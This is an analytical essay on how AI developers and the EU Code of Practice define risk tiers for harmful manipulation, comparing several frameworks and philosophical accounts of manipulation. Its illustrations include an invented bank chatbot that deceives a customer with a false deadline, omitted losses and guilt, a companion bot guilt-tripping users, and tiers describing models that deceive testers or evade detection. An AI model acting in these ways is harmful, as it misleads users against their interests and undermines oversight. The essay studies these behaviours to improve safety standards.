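# Defining a Risk Tier for Harmful Manipulation by AI

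## What a risk tier does and why manipulation has one

A risk tier is a defined level of capability or risk at which an AI model's developer must apply specified safeguards. Companies that build the most advanced models use these tiers to decide when a model needs stronger protection and when to withhold the model, and regulators in the European Union expect to see them. Most existing tiers cover help with weapons or cyberattacks, but a few cover harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here means that a model changes what people believe or do by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, and so leads them, or is likely to lead them, to act against their own interests. Manipulation has the least settled definition of the dangers that developers sort into tiers.

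### From a threat to a safeguard

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers as categories of expected harm, with the responses that apply to a system at each level fixed in advance. Much of the value comes from fixing them early, because a company that has finished a model, and whose rival is about to release one, has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk tolerable. If it committed to a threshold and a response a year earlier, it can't relax its standard unnoticed.

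OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) was published in May to show how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The company first looks for risks of severe harm, which include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It then works out how a model could contribute. For example, someone with a little laboratory training might want to make a known toxin but keep failing because there is no expert to ask. The capability level is what a model would have to be able to do for that person to succeed.

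By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies based on this kind of reasoning, according to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along a given path.

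Developers then test whether a model has reached the level. They cannot check this directly by letting people build a weapon, so they measure something close to it, such as how well the model answers practical laboratory questions, or how much better people do at a related task with the model than with an internet search. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would signal a new tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score is not conclusive, so the company then turns to expert red-teamers (specialists who try to draw dangerous help out of the model) and outside evaluators before judging all the evidence.

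Even a careful test tends to understate what a model can do, because better prompting or new software around the model may draw out more after release. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time result as a lower bound. Caputo and colleagues list the same weakness among the drawbacks of capability tests, along with the risk of missing dangers in a model whose abilities are uneven. To leave a safety margin, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a risk threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

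Crossing the threshold can delay a model's release. If the risk is still too high with safeguards in place, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures reduce it. METR found that nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

OpenAI went through the sequence publicly in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. The levels came from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a separate document that sets company policy and in places goes beyond what the law requires. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that with the right tools and access the model could find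 unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra became the first OpenAI model at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its thresholds may change.

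Who should choose the levels is a political question, and Caputo and colleagues observed in 2025 that governments had mostly left it to the companies. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has since argued for common standards that would require every developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

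### What a specific tier looks like

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model reaches Tier 2 when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This definition is nearly identical to the "High" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, and each part of it serves a separate purpose.

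OpenAI specifies an actor, a comparison and a result. The actor is a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and the result is the creation of a threat already known to science. An evaluator designing a study can use the actor to decide whom to recruit, the comparison to decide what the control group may use, and the result to decide what to score. Without the comparison, a model that merely repeated a textbook would count as dangerous whenever a novice did well with it.

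The fixed year also keeps the baseline from drifting. If evaluators compared each new model only with the previous one, every change might look small, even if together the changes had taken novices from failure to success. Comparing each model with a baseline of 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, shows the total change.

A Tier 1 model offers minimal advantage over public information and search engines, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 3 model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory tools and equipment, can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI gives examples for each tier, and those for Tier 2 include detailed information that is hard for a non-specialist to find on the open internet, resembles direct contact with a subject expert, and allows successful troubleshooting.

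Other companies' biological thresholds have similar components. The table compares OpenAI's tier with three thresholds that METR quotes from policies current in December 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with what | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |
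| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | No baseline in the wording | Create or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Microsoft, High (one of two routes) | Medium-skilled actors, for example with a science or engineering education | No baseline in the wording | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |

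None of these is exact. OpenAI's tier doesn't quantify "meaningful", and "basic relevant technical background" could cover a first-year student or a working technician. The tier also includes no estimate of how likely an attack is. Caputo and colleagues would prefer such estimates where the science allows them, as in a matrix where a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. The biological tier is therefore a fairly modest standard to hold manipulation to, since it specifies what evaluators should look for but leaves much to their judgement.

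### Why manipulation has a tier at all

Manipulation has a risk tier in large part because of EU regulation. The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the market. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that providers can voluntarily follow to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Providers may also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories to the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to sorting systemic risks into tiers.

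Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, signatories must define tiers in terms of model capabilities, to which they may add propensities (how readily a model behaves in a certain way), risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

That last condition rules out a scheme that describes only what models can already do. To meet it, a developer has to describe a more dangerous model, which requires a fair idea of how dangerous its present model is. The meaning of "measurable" is less clear because the chapter's glossary doesn't define it. Elsewhere, the chapter lets signatories express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so a measurable tier probably doesn't need a number, but it does need some observation that would place a model above or below it.

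Signatories also commit to outlining the safeguards each tier would require and estimating when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their models have reached so far. They may proceed with a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as weak tests and safeguards that users circumvent.

For most risks, signatories may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. The Code requires tiers for four risks, which signatories must identify in every full assessment: CBRN threats, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the chapter therefore needs a manipulation tier, even if it thinks the concept is too undeveloped to support one.

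Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named harmful manipulation among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, though the Commission has not identified the recipients.

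OpenAI stopped assessing its models for persuasion in April 2025, when recent models had already reached its "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. METR compared twelve companies' policies that December, and only those of Google DeepMind and the chip maker NVIDIA listed manipulation among the threats they cover.

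OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers manipulation again, but only briefly. It has a table of three tiers for each of cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control, but no levels for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that safeguards on the deployed service, such as monitoring after release, may suit these risks better than testing the model beforehand. This is partly right, because an influence campaign's success depends on accounts, audiences and spread, which a tester cannot see in a model before release. But the Code calls for tiers based on capabilities, and monitoring is a safeguard, so it cannot replace a way of deciding which models need it. OpenAI may still have tiers for manipulation, since the public framework summarises a fuller one that the EU's AI Office can read without redactions, but outsiders have no way to check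 them.

### The terms, and a first example

These working definitions separate kinds of influence that everyday speech runs together. Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, and it is rational when it works through reasons and evidence they can examine. Manipulation is changing beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Deception, in the European Commission's chapter, covers model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behaviour that evades oversight. Coercion is making someone comply through force or threats that leave them no acceptable alternative. Nudging is steering a choice by changing how the options appear, while keeping all of them available and about as easy and affordable as before.

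These overlap. A lie that frightens someone into a purchase is both deceptive and manipulative, while repeating a true remark at the right moment to stir up guilt can be manipulative without being deceptive. Philosophers disagree about several of the boundaries.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), from Google DeepMind, contrasts two hypothetical AI models. One gives a person facts for a well-informed healthcare decision, which improves the person's well-being. The other uses fear to press the person into an ill-informed decision that damages their health. A risk tier has to capture this difference, and few people would classify the two cases alike. But the cases differ in both means and outcome, so they do not settle whether a tier should include a model that frightens a patient into taking a badly needed medicine, or one that gives accurate facts to a patient who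 then chooses badly.

A manipulation tier as usable as the biological one is hard to define because the parts of OpenAI's Tier 2 do not carry over easily. The actor in Tier 2 is a user who wants to harm other people. In manipulation, the user may be the victim, and the party at fault may be whoever instructed the model, or there may be no party at fault. The baseline for comparison also differs. Few novices could make a biological weapon with the tools of 2021, but advertisers, fraudsters and relatives have long manipulated people successfully, so a model has to be measured against a baseline well above zero.

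The result may be the hardest part to carry over to manipulation. A novice either has or hasn't made a known pathogen, but people's minds change by degrees, and whether a change is harmful depends on what was good for that person. Caputo and colleagues think that damage to the information environment and to fundamental rights may be inherently qualitative. Where harm can't be quantified, they suggest defining tiers by scenarios, with the full harm in the top tier and partial forms of it in lower tiers. The scenarios still have to be specific enough that two teams independently evaluating the same model would usually place it in the same tier.

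## How current frameworks define harmful manipulation, and where the wording is too vague

OpenAI graded its models on persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. The top level concerned models that could get people to act against their "natural interest". That wording defines the danger by its outcome and doesn't specify the means, so a model that talked people into a ruinous choice with honest arguments would count, as would one that lied to them. It is also unclear what "natural" means. Someone who gives their savings to charity acts against a financial interest, but perhaps not against anything they care about.

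OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The definitions that the European Commission, Google, OpenAI and xAI have published since then refer to harm in general or to damage to democracy, and do not mention whether people act against their own interests.

### The definitions since 2025

The Commission's Code of July 2025 defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The full definition, which METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) reproduces, also covers models that significantly enhance these capabilities. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people do not notice or could not reasonably detect. It lists possible damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including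 exploitation based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or disability.

Naming decision-makers is useful because a model that misled one central banker could do great damage without reaching many people. The definition is weaker on the means of manipulation. Suppose a health ministry uses a chatbot to raise vaccination rates and has it answer each person's particular worries. The ministry is using persuasion and personalised targeting on a large population to change behaviour. Whether this is harmful manipulation depends entirely on whether it counts as "distortion", which the definition does not explain. The definition does not require secrecy either, since the Code says only that the risk arises "particularly" where people are unaware of the influence.

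METR wrote its example framework in August 2025 as a template for developers who want to follow the Code. The framework copies the Code's definition of harmful manipulation and notes that developers should define a measurable tier for the risk, but it leaves an ellipsis where the tier would go. METR did propose thresholds for other risks. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research tier if it succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of human researchers.

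METR uses a different method for chemical and biological weapons, where a direct test is impractical. Developers had already treated three models, including Claude Opus 4, as possibly past a similar threshold, so METR presumes that any model with similar scores on the relevant benchmarks has reached the tier too. This method requires at least one model that developers agree to treat as past the threshold.

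Under the blank manipulation tier, METR did list safeguards that developers might use: filtering a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring conversations, and working with social media platforms to limit uses that would undermine democratic processes. A company using the template would therefore know what to do once a model reached the threshold, but not what the threshold was. METR also sketched example scenarios for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. The template is only a draft and METR invites developers to replace its tiers, so the blank doesn't prove that nobody can define a manipulation tier.

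Google DeepMind introduced a critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation in September 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) keeps the level and still labels it exploratory. A model reaches it when its "manipulative capabilities" enable it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at ...".

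In the April revision, Google strengthened the security it recommends for models at this level, to guard against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also created a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set such thresholds for CBRN threats and for misaligned models, but not for manipulation. A model that could do significant but not severe harm by manipulating people therefore falls below the only manipulation threshold.

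OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, shortens the Code's phrase to "strategic distortion of human behavior", omitting beliefs. It also replaces the Code's list of means with examples of use: influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. These examples are all political. The definition could also cover a chatbot that talks lonely people into handing over their savings, since OpenAI introduces its examples with "including", but a reader would not think of that case first. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for its three other risks, but not yet for manipulation.

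xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, gives the shortest definition. Its framework of 30 June 2026 describes the risk as someone misusing a model with "high manipulative capabilities" in a way that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. A footnote credits the terminology to the EU's Code, but the wording is almost identical to Google's general description of the risk. The framework has a subsection each on CBRN threats, loss of control and cyberattacks, and mentions benchmarks for all three, but it has no subsection or benchmark for manipulation. xAI also promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, but the framework doesn't set out any tiers.

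xAI does address some related behaviour elsewhere. It measures whether its models tend to deceive users or flatter them, and treats both tendencies as possible contributors to loss of control. So a developer may already collect evidence relevant to manipulation and file it under another risk.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but its announcement that month did not list manipulation among the risks. By July 2026, Anthropic's transparency page listed manipulation among the risks the framework covers with a system of tiers, but did not define it. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for manipulation. OpenAI similarly covers manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, but no longer in its own Preparedness Framework. This suggests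 that both companies cover the risk mainly because the law expects it, which may help to explain why they have written so little about it.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 would carry out influence operations autonomously, and graded its replies on election integrity. Grading replies can show how a model handles a harmful request, but not how many people would change their minds if the model complied.

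### Which elements the definitions contain

OpenAI's biological tier has three elements: an actor, a comparison and a result. A manipulation tier needs more, because the model may influence its users or other people, and because honest persuasion can have the same effect as manipulation. The table sorts the wording of four definitions by element.

| Element | EU Code | Google, level 1 | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI |
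|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | "Manipulative capabilities", not explained | "Strategic distortion", not explained | "High manipulative capabilities", not explained |
| Target | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | People in "identified high stakes contexts", with no list | Public opinion and democratic processes, as examples | None |
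| Effect | Distorted behaviour or beliefs | Systematic and substantial change in beliefs and behaviour | Distorted behaviour | None |
| Baseline | None, though "enhancing" implies a comparison | A world without generative AI, for the harm only | None | None |
| Harm | Damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights | "Expected harm" of no stated kind | Damage to democratic processes, as an example | "Harm" of no stated kind |
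| Scale | "Large populations", without a number | "Severe", without a number | Coordinated campaigns, without a number | "Large scale", without a number |
| Test | None | None for this level | None; monitoring after release preferred | None |

The Code is the most specific about means, targets and harm, but it defines a risk and leaves developers to work out the level at which a model poses it. Only Google describes a level that a model could reach. Google is also the only one of the four to state a baseline, which appears in a footnote to its biological threshold but also applies to manipulation. None of the four names a test or specifies how many people a model would have to influence.

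OpenAI's general threshold for severe harm, which is based on deaths or financial losses from a single incident, fits manipulation poorly. An influence campaign consists of many small contacts over weeks or months, and a stolen election might cause no deaths and no measurable financial loss.

### Google's sentence, phrase by phrase

Google's level comes closest to a usable tier, but most of its terms have at least two reasonable meanings, and a model could meet a term under one meaning but not another.

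"Manipulative capabilities" could mean the ability to change minds by any method, including good arguments, or only by bypassing people's reasoning. Google's glossary does not settle which is meant, since it defines harmful manipulation as the risk from models with "high manipulative capabilities". Google DeepMind's researchers have drawn the distinction elsewhere, as when King contrasts a model that informs a patient with one that frightens them, but the framework does not adopt it. An evaluator who takes the broad meaning will score a model's total effect on opinion, while one who takes the narrow meaning has to separate the effect of manipulation from that of everything else the model said.

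"Systematically" may describe how reliable the effect is or how deliberate the method is. A fraud model that studies each target, builds trust for a week and then asks for money, but succeeds with only one person in 200, is systematic only in its method. A model whose confident tone nudges nearly everyone slightly towards the opinion it states has a reliable effect, though its method may not be deliberate.

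"Substantially" could refer to a large change in one person or to a change with large consequences. Moving the average voter by two points on a 100-point scale is hardly noticeable in any individual, yet it could decide a close referendum. Persuading one man to stop taking his heart medicine is an enormous change for him but would not noticeably move a population average. The word also doesn't specify how long a change must last, so an evaluator has to decide whether a belief that fades after a week counts.

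The phrase "beliefs and behavior" is ambiguous. If a model must change both to reach the level, a study that measures only opinions can never show that it has done so. If changing either is enough, a survey can show it, and the level becomes much easier to reach. The choice of reading also affects the cost of evaluation, because surveys are cheaper than observing behaviour.

In the phrase "identified high stakes contexts", both "identified" and "stakes" are unclear. Google may have identified the contexts in advance, in which case there is a list that evaluators should test the model on. Or evaluators may identify contexts as they go, and could then choose easy or hard ones. The stakes could be those of the individual or those of society. A conversation about a pension is high stakes for the pensioner and trivial for the state, while roughly the reverse is true of one vote in a national election.

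Google's level also requires the change to occur "over the course of interactions with the model", which could be interpreted to cover only people who converse with it. If a propagandist used the model to write a fake news article, people who read it on social media would then fall outside Google's level, even though influence operations of this sort are OpenAI's leading example of harmful manipulation. A broader interpretation would include those readers by counting the propagandist's own sessions with the model as the interactions. The phrase also leaves open whether a test should last for one conversation or for months of daily use.

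Google's baseline of a world without generative AI is more specific, but it still allows two comparisons. Evaluators could compare the model with no persuasion at all, or with the advertisers, canvassers and fraudsters who would be active even without generative AI. Google also applies this baseline only to "additional expected harm". It gives none for the change in beliefs and behaviour, which is the part an experiment can measure.

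"Severe scale" might mean many people or deep injury. If ten million people each waste €20, they lose €200 million in total, but none is badly hurt. Five hundred people who lose their homes each suffer far more, though their total loss may be smaller. Google explains its choice of security measures by the "lower velocity" of the harm and by society's ability to defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons suggest a slow, widespread campaign more than an attack on a few individuals, but evaluators should not have to infer what scale of harm Google means from its explanation of security measures.

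It is also unclear whether Google's manipulation level covers harm that nobody intended. Google files manipulation under misuse, which it describes as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to make them feel guilty when they leave, though nobody meant to hurt anyone. The level's wording fits this case because it mentions only what the model can do, but its placement under misuse suggests that the case belongs elsewhere. Google treats misaligned models as a separate risk, but its thresholds there concern escape from human control and the acceleration of AI research.

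### Mass influence and cognitive vulnerabilities

A developer that tries to avoid these problems by describing the danger more vividly may make its tier harder to apply. For example, a tier covering any model "capable of mass influence that exploits cognitive vulnerabilities" is harder to apply than Google's wording, even though it sounds more specific because it names a mechanism.

"Mass" could refer to the number of people who see a message or the number whose minds it changes. A campaign that reaches 50 million people and changes 5,000 minds is mass influence by the first measure but not by the second. "Mass" could also describe how the influence is delivered. A post that a million people read and a million private conversations, each tailored to one listener, both reach a mass audience, but outsiders can read and answer only the post.

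"Influence" on its own is broader than anything in the four definitions, and covers even a weather forecast that makes people carry umbrellas. The developer could mean any change in behaviour or only change for the worse, and the tier would need to state the harm to make clear which is meant.

The remaining terms, "exploit" and "cognitive vulnerabilities", are meant to identify what makes the influence wrong, but both are ambiguous. "Exploit" could mean that a model detects a weakness in a particular person and chooses its words accordingly, or only that its text happens to work better on people with that weakness. An evaluator could look for the first in a transcript, but testing for the second requires comparing groups of people. "Cognitive vulnerabilities" might mean habits of mind that nearly everyone has, such as giving too much weight to vivid examples, or conditions that affect some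 people at some times, such as grief. The first reading would put almost all advertising in the tier, because advertising exploits such habits. Under the second, a model could mislead a whole electorate of healthy, calm adults without reaching the tier.

The phrase also has no baseline, so a developer could argue that every model has reached the tier or that none has.

### One result, two verdicts

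A hypothetical example shows how such gaps affect a decision. An evaluator recruits 1,000 adult volunteers and asks them to rate, from 0 to 100, their support for a plan to ration water during droughts. Half of them then spend fifteen minutes talking to a model instructed to win them over to the plan by whatever works. The other half talk to the same model about cooking. Average support starts at 50 in both groups, then rises to 60 in the first group and stays at 50 in the second.

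The result is statistically significant. If ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 13 points. Two careful assessors, Ana and Ben, accept all of this, but Ana concludes that the model has reached Google's level and Ben concludes that it hasn't.

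They disagree about the means. Ana counts all ten points, since the model was allowed to use any tactic and the tactics worked. Ben finds false urgency or invented facts in 150 of the 500 transcripts about the plan. The people in those conversations moved by ten points on average, as did those in the other 350. He infers that manipulation added nothing and that the study measured ordinary persuasion. Ana replies that the model may have saved its worst tactics for the most stubborn people, who would otherwise have moved less. If the definition had limited the tier to manipulative means, the evaluator would have known to add a comparison group that talked to a model restricted to honest arguments.

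Ana and Ben also disagree about whether the model's effect meets the definition. The average comes from 100 people who moved by 50 points each, from opposing the plan to supporting it, and 400 who did not move at all. Ana considers a complete reversal in a fifth of the group substantial by any standard. Ben can't call the effect systematic when the model failed with four people in five. The evaluator also invited everyone to sign a petition for the plan, and 30 people signed after discussing it with the model, compared with 25 in the cooking group. That difference could easily be chance. Ben concludes that behaviour did not change, while Ana thinks the change in opinion is enough. The definition is too vague about the effect because it does not specify how many people must change, by how much, or whether they must act.

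Ana and Ben disagree about context because there is no list of targets. Ana considers the topic high stakes because rationing would affect every household in the region. Ben points out that the volunteers risked nothing by moving a slider on a screen, and he knows of no list of high-stakes contexts that includes water policy.

Ana and Ben also disagree about the baseline. In an earlier study, human canvassers moved similar volunteers by eight points in the same fifteen minutes. Ben subtracts those eight points and credits the model with the remaining two. Ana compares the model with the cooking group, and adds that no team of canvassers could hold a million conversations in an evening. Google's footnote sets the baseline as a world without generative AI, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement, because that world has canvassers but too few to hold that many conversations.

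The last difficulty is judging harm and scale. Ana reasons that if ten million people had the same conversation and responded as the volunteers did, two million would change sides, enough to decide most referendums. Ben answers that a model can't make ten million people sit through fifteen minutes on drought policy, and that the plan's opponents could use a similar model. He adds that rationing might be good for the region. The term "severe scale" covers both Ana's estimate of how far the influence could spread and Ben's question about what damage it would do, but gives no figure for either.

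Expanding the study to 100,000 volunteers would shrink the margin of error from three points to about 0.3, but it would not settle any of Ana and Ben's disagreements. They disagree about what to count, and whoever writes the tier has to decide that before anyone collects data.

### What young research does and does not excuse

Google and OpenAI give the same reason for their caution. Google calls research on harmful manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and warns that the level may change substantially. OpenAI cites the risk's "nascency". The explanation is reasonable but limited. Nobody can yet use a ten-point shift in a short experiment to calculate the probability that a model will swing an election or empty people's bank accounts. A company that published an exact threshold today would be guessing, and a bad number could do harm if developers tuned their models to score just below it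 or evaluators ignored a danger it did not capture.

This excuses the lack of a proven threshold, but not the omission of elements that are matters of choice. OpenAI, for example, picked 2021 as a sensible baseline year for its biological tier rather than deriving it from research. Google could likewise decide whether its manipulation level compares a model with no message or with a human canvasser, and could publish the contexts it has identified. Google also says it sets "alert thresholds" for its CCLs, which warn that a model is getting close to them. If it has an alert threshold for manipulation, it has already chosen some evidence that would trigger the alert, and it could describe that evidence in the framework.

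Uncertainty also doesn't prevent a company from writing tiers. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory too, and says they may evolve substantially, yet it wrote three of them with examples. For instance, a model is at Tier 1 if it deceives people only in narrow scenarios where a tester has pushed it to do so, and at Tier 2 if it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. These descriptions are specific enough for outsiders to dispute. So is METR's cyber tier, which sets a threshold of eight hours even though METR warns that benchmark scores don't map clearly onto real-world harm.

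Vague thresholds are also common where the research is older. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies, found that the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds for risks in general. It urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. The newness of manipulation research can't explain this. A likelier explanation is that a loose definition leaves a company free to decide what it means after seeing the results. The company can use that freedom to be cautious, as OpenAI did when it treated models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were, or to release a profitable model on Ben's reasoning when Ana's was at least as good.

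A provisional definition would limit that freedom with little downside. Google could publish its contexts, its comparison group and a trial figure for the size of the effect. It reviews its framework at least once a year, so it could correct them at the next review if the evidence didn't support them.

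## What makes influence manipulative rather than persuasive

Google's manipulation level depends on "manipulative capabilities" but doesn't explain them, so two careful assessors can disagree about whether the same study shows manipulation or ordinary argument. To agree, they need a test of how a model tries to influence people, and it must work on what the model wrote. Philosophers have proposed several such tests, mostly with people in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision March 2026) opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt their own judgement. Each definition it reviews has trouble either covering all ten or excluding influence that seems harmless.

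An invented conversation shows where the definitions differ. Ruth has €20,000 in a savings account. Her bank presents its chatbot as a financial adviser, but has instructed it to get customers to invest in the bank's own fund without disclosing that aim. The chatbot truthfully tells Ruth that the fund gained 9% last year, but omits that it lost 14% the year before. It falsely says the offer closes at midnight, and adds that parents who love their children plan ahead. Ruth thinks it over for ten minutes and moves the money into the fund.

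### Five accounts and the cases against them

The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason, if taken literally, misses most of the manipulation it should cover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the ten tactics bypasses reason completely. The clearest case that would fit is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message flashes past too fast to notice and viewers buy a drink without having thought about it. An assessor who took the idea literally would search the transcript for words that influenced Ruth without any thought on her part, and would find none, because she weighed up what she read.

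A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. The assessor would then flag the remark about loving parents, but would also have to flag graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, and appeals to the Golden Rule that ask people to imagine being on the receiving end. Few people would call either manipulative. A definition that speaks of "bypassing or weakening" a person's ability to reason therefore depends almost entirely on "weakening" to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and needs to explain what weakening involves.

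The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. An assessor can check for each of these. The midnight deadline gave Ruth a false belief, and leaving out the loss made her pay too much attention to one good year. If the remark about parents made her feel guilty without cause, that emotion also fell short.

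The strongest counterexample is open pressure. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times doesn't give the parent a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. King's description of harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices also leaves out nagging, which involves no trick. Noggle tries to account for pressure in his newer "Mistake Account" (2025), where he argues that it works when people give in against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. But a parent who buys the phone to get a quiet week may have weighed the choice correctly.

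Philosophers also disagree about whose standards decide that a belief or emotion is faulty. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own standards, so lying counts as manipulation but passing on an honest mistake does not. Others use an objective standard, under which a nurse who passes on an outdated dosage in good faith would be a manipulator. The choice matters a great deal for language models because they often state falsehoods and their "own standards" are hard to identify.

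In a third account, influence must be secret to count as manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision-making" by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns users of manipulation, similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. Under this definition, an assessor would need the bank's instructions as well as the transcript, because nothing the chatbot wrote reveals its aim.

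Nagging and guilt trips are again counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, since the target usually knows what is going on. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the hidden-influence view for this reason. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, defend something close to it, arguing that a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while one who knows and does not accept it has been coerced. But coercion leaves no acceptable alternative, and the parent of the nagging teenager can refuse. If visible pressure could never be manipulative, the definition would exclude a companion chatbot that told a lonely user every evening how miserable it would be without him.

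Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, the manipulator uses a method without regard for whether it reveals reasons for the other person to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes. Ruth's chatbot never asked when she would need the money. An assessor could test for carelessness by running the chatbot with two customers, one who can leave the money alone for twenty years and one who needs it in March. If both get the same pitch, the chatbot is trying to sell regardless of whether the customer has a reason to buy.

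On this account, influence can be manipulative without lies or secrecy, which makes the account attractive for assessing software, but it is too broad. Someone who wears a good suit to a job interview wants to make an impression and probably hasn't considered whether the suit gives the employer a reason to hire him. He is careless in Klenk's sense but hardly manipulative. A barrister would also fail the two-customer test because she argues for whoever hired her, even though everyone in the courtroom knows she is doing so.

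The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept. In a 2025 book he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and argues that an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. In earlier work he defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. An assessor using this definition would ask whether Ruth had a fair chance to think, and the invented deadline is the clearest sign that she did not. The smoking pictures are again an awkward case, because they work partly through disgust, and the word "sufficiently" leaves the assessor to decide whether that is acceptable. If the definition depends on what governments should regulate, people who disagree about regulation will also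 disagree about what is manipulative.

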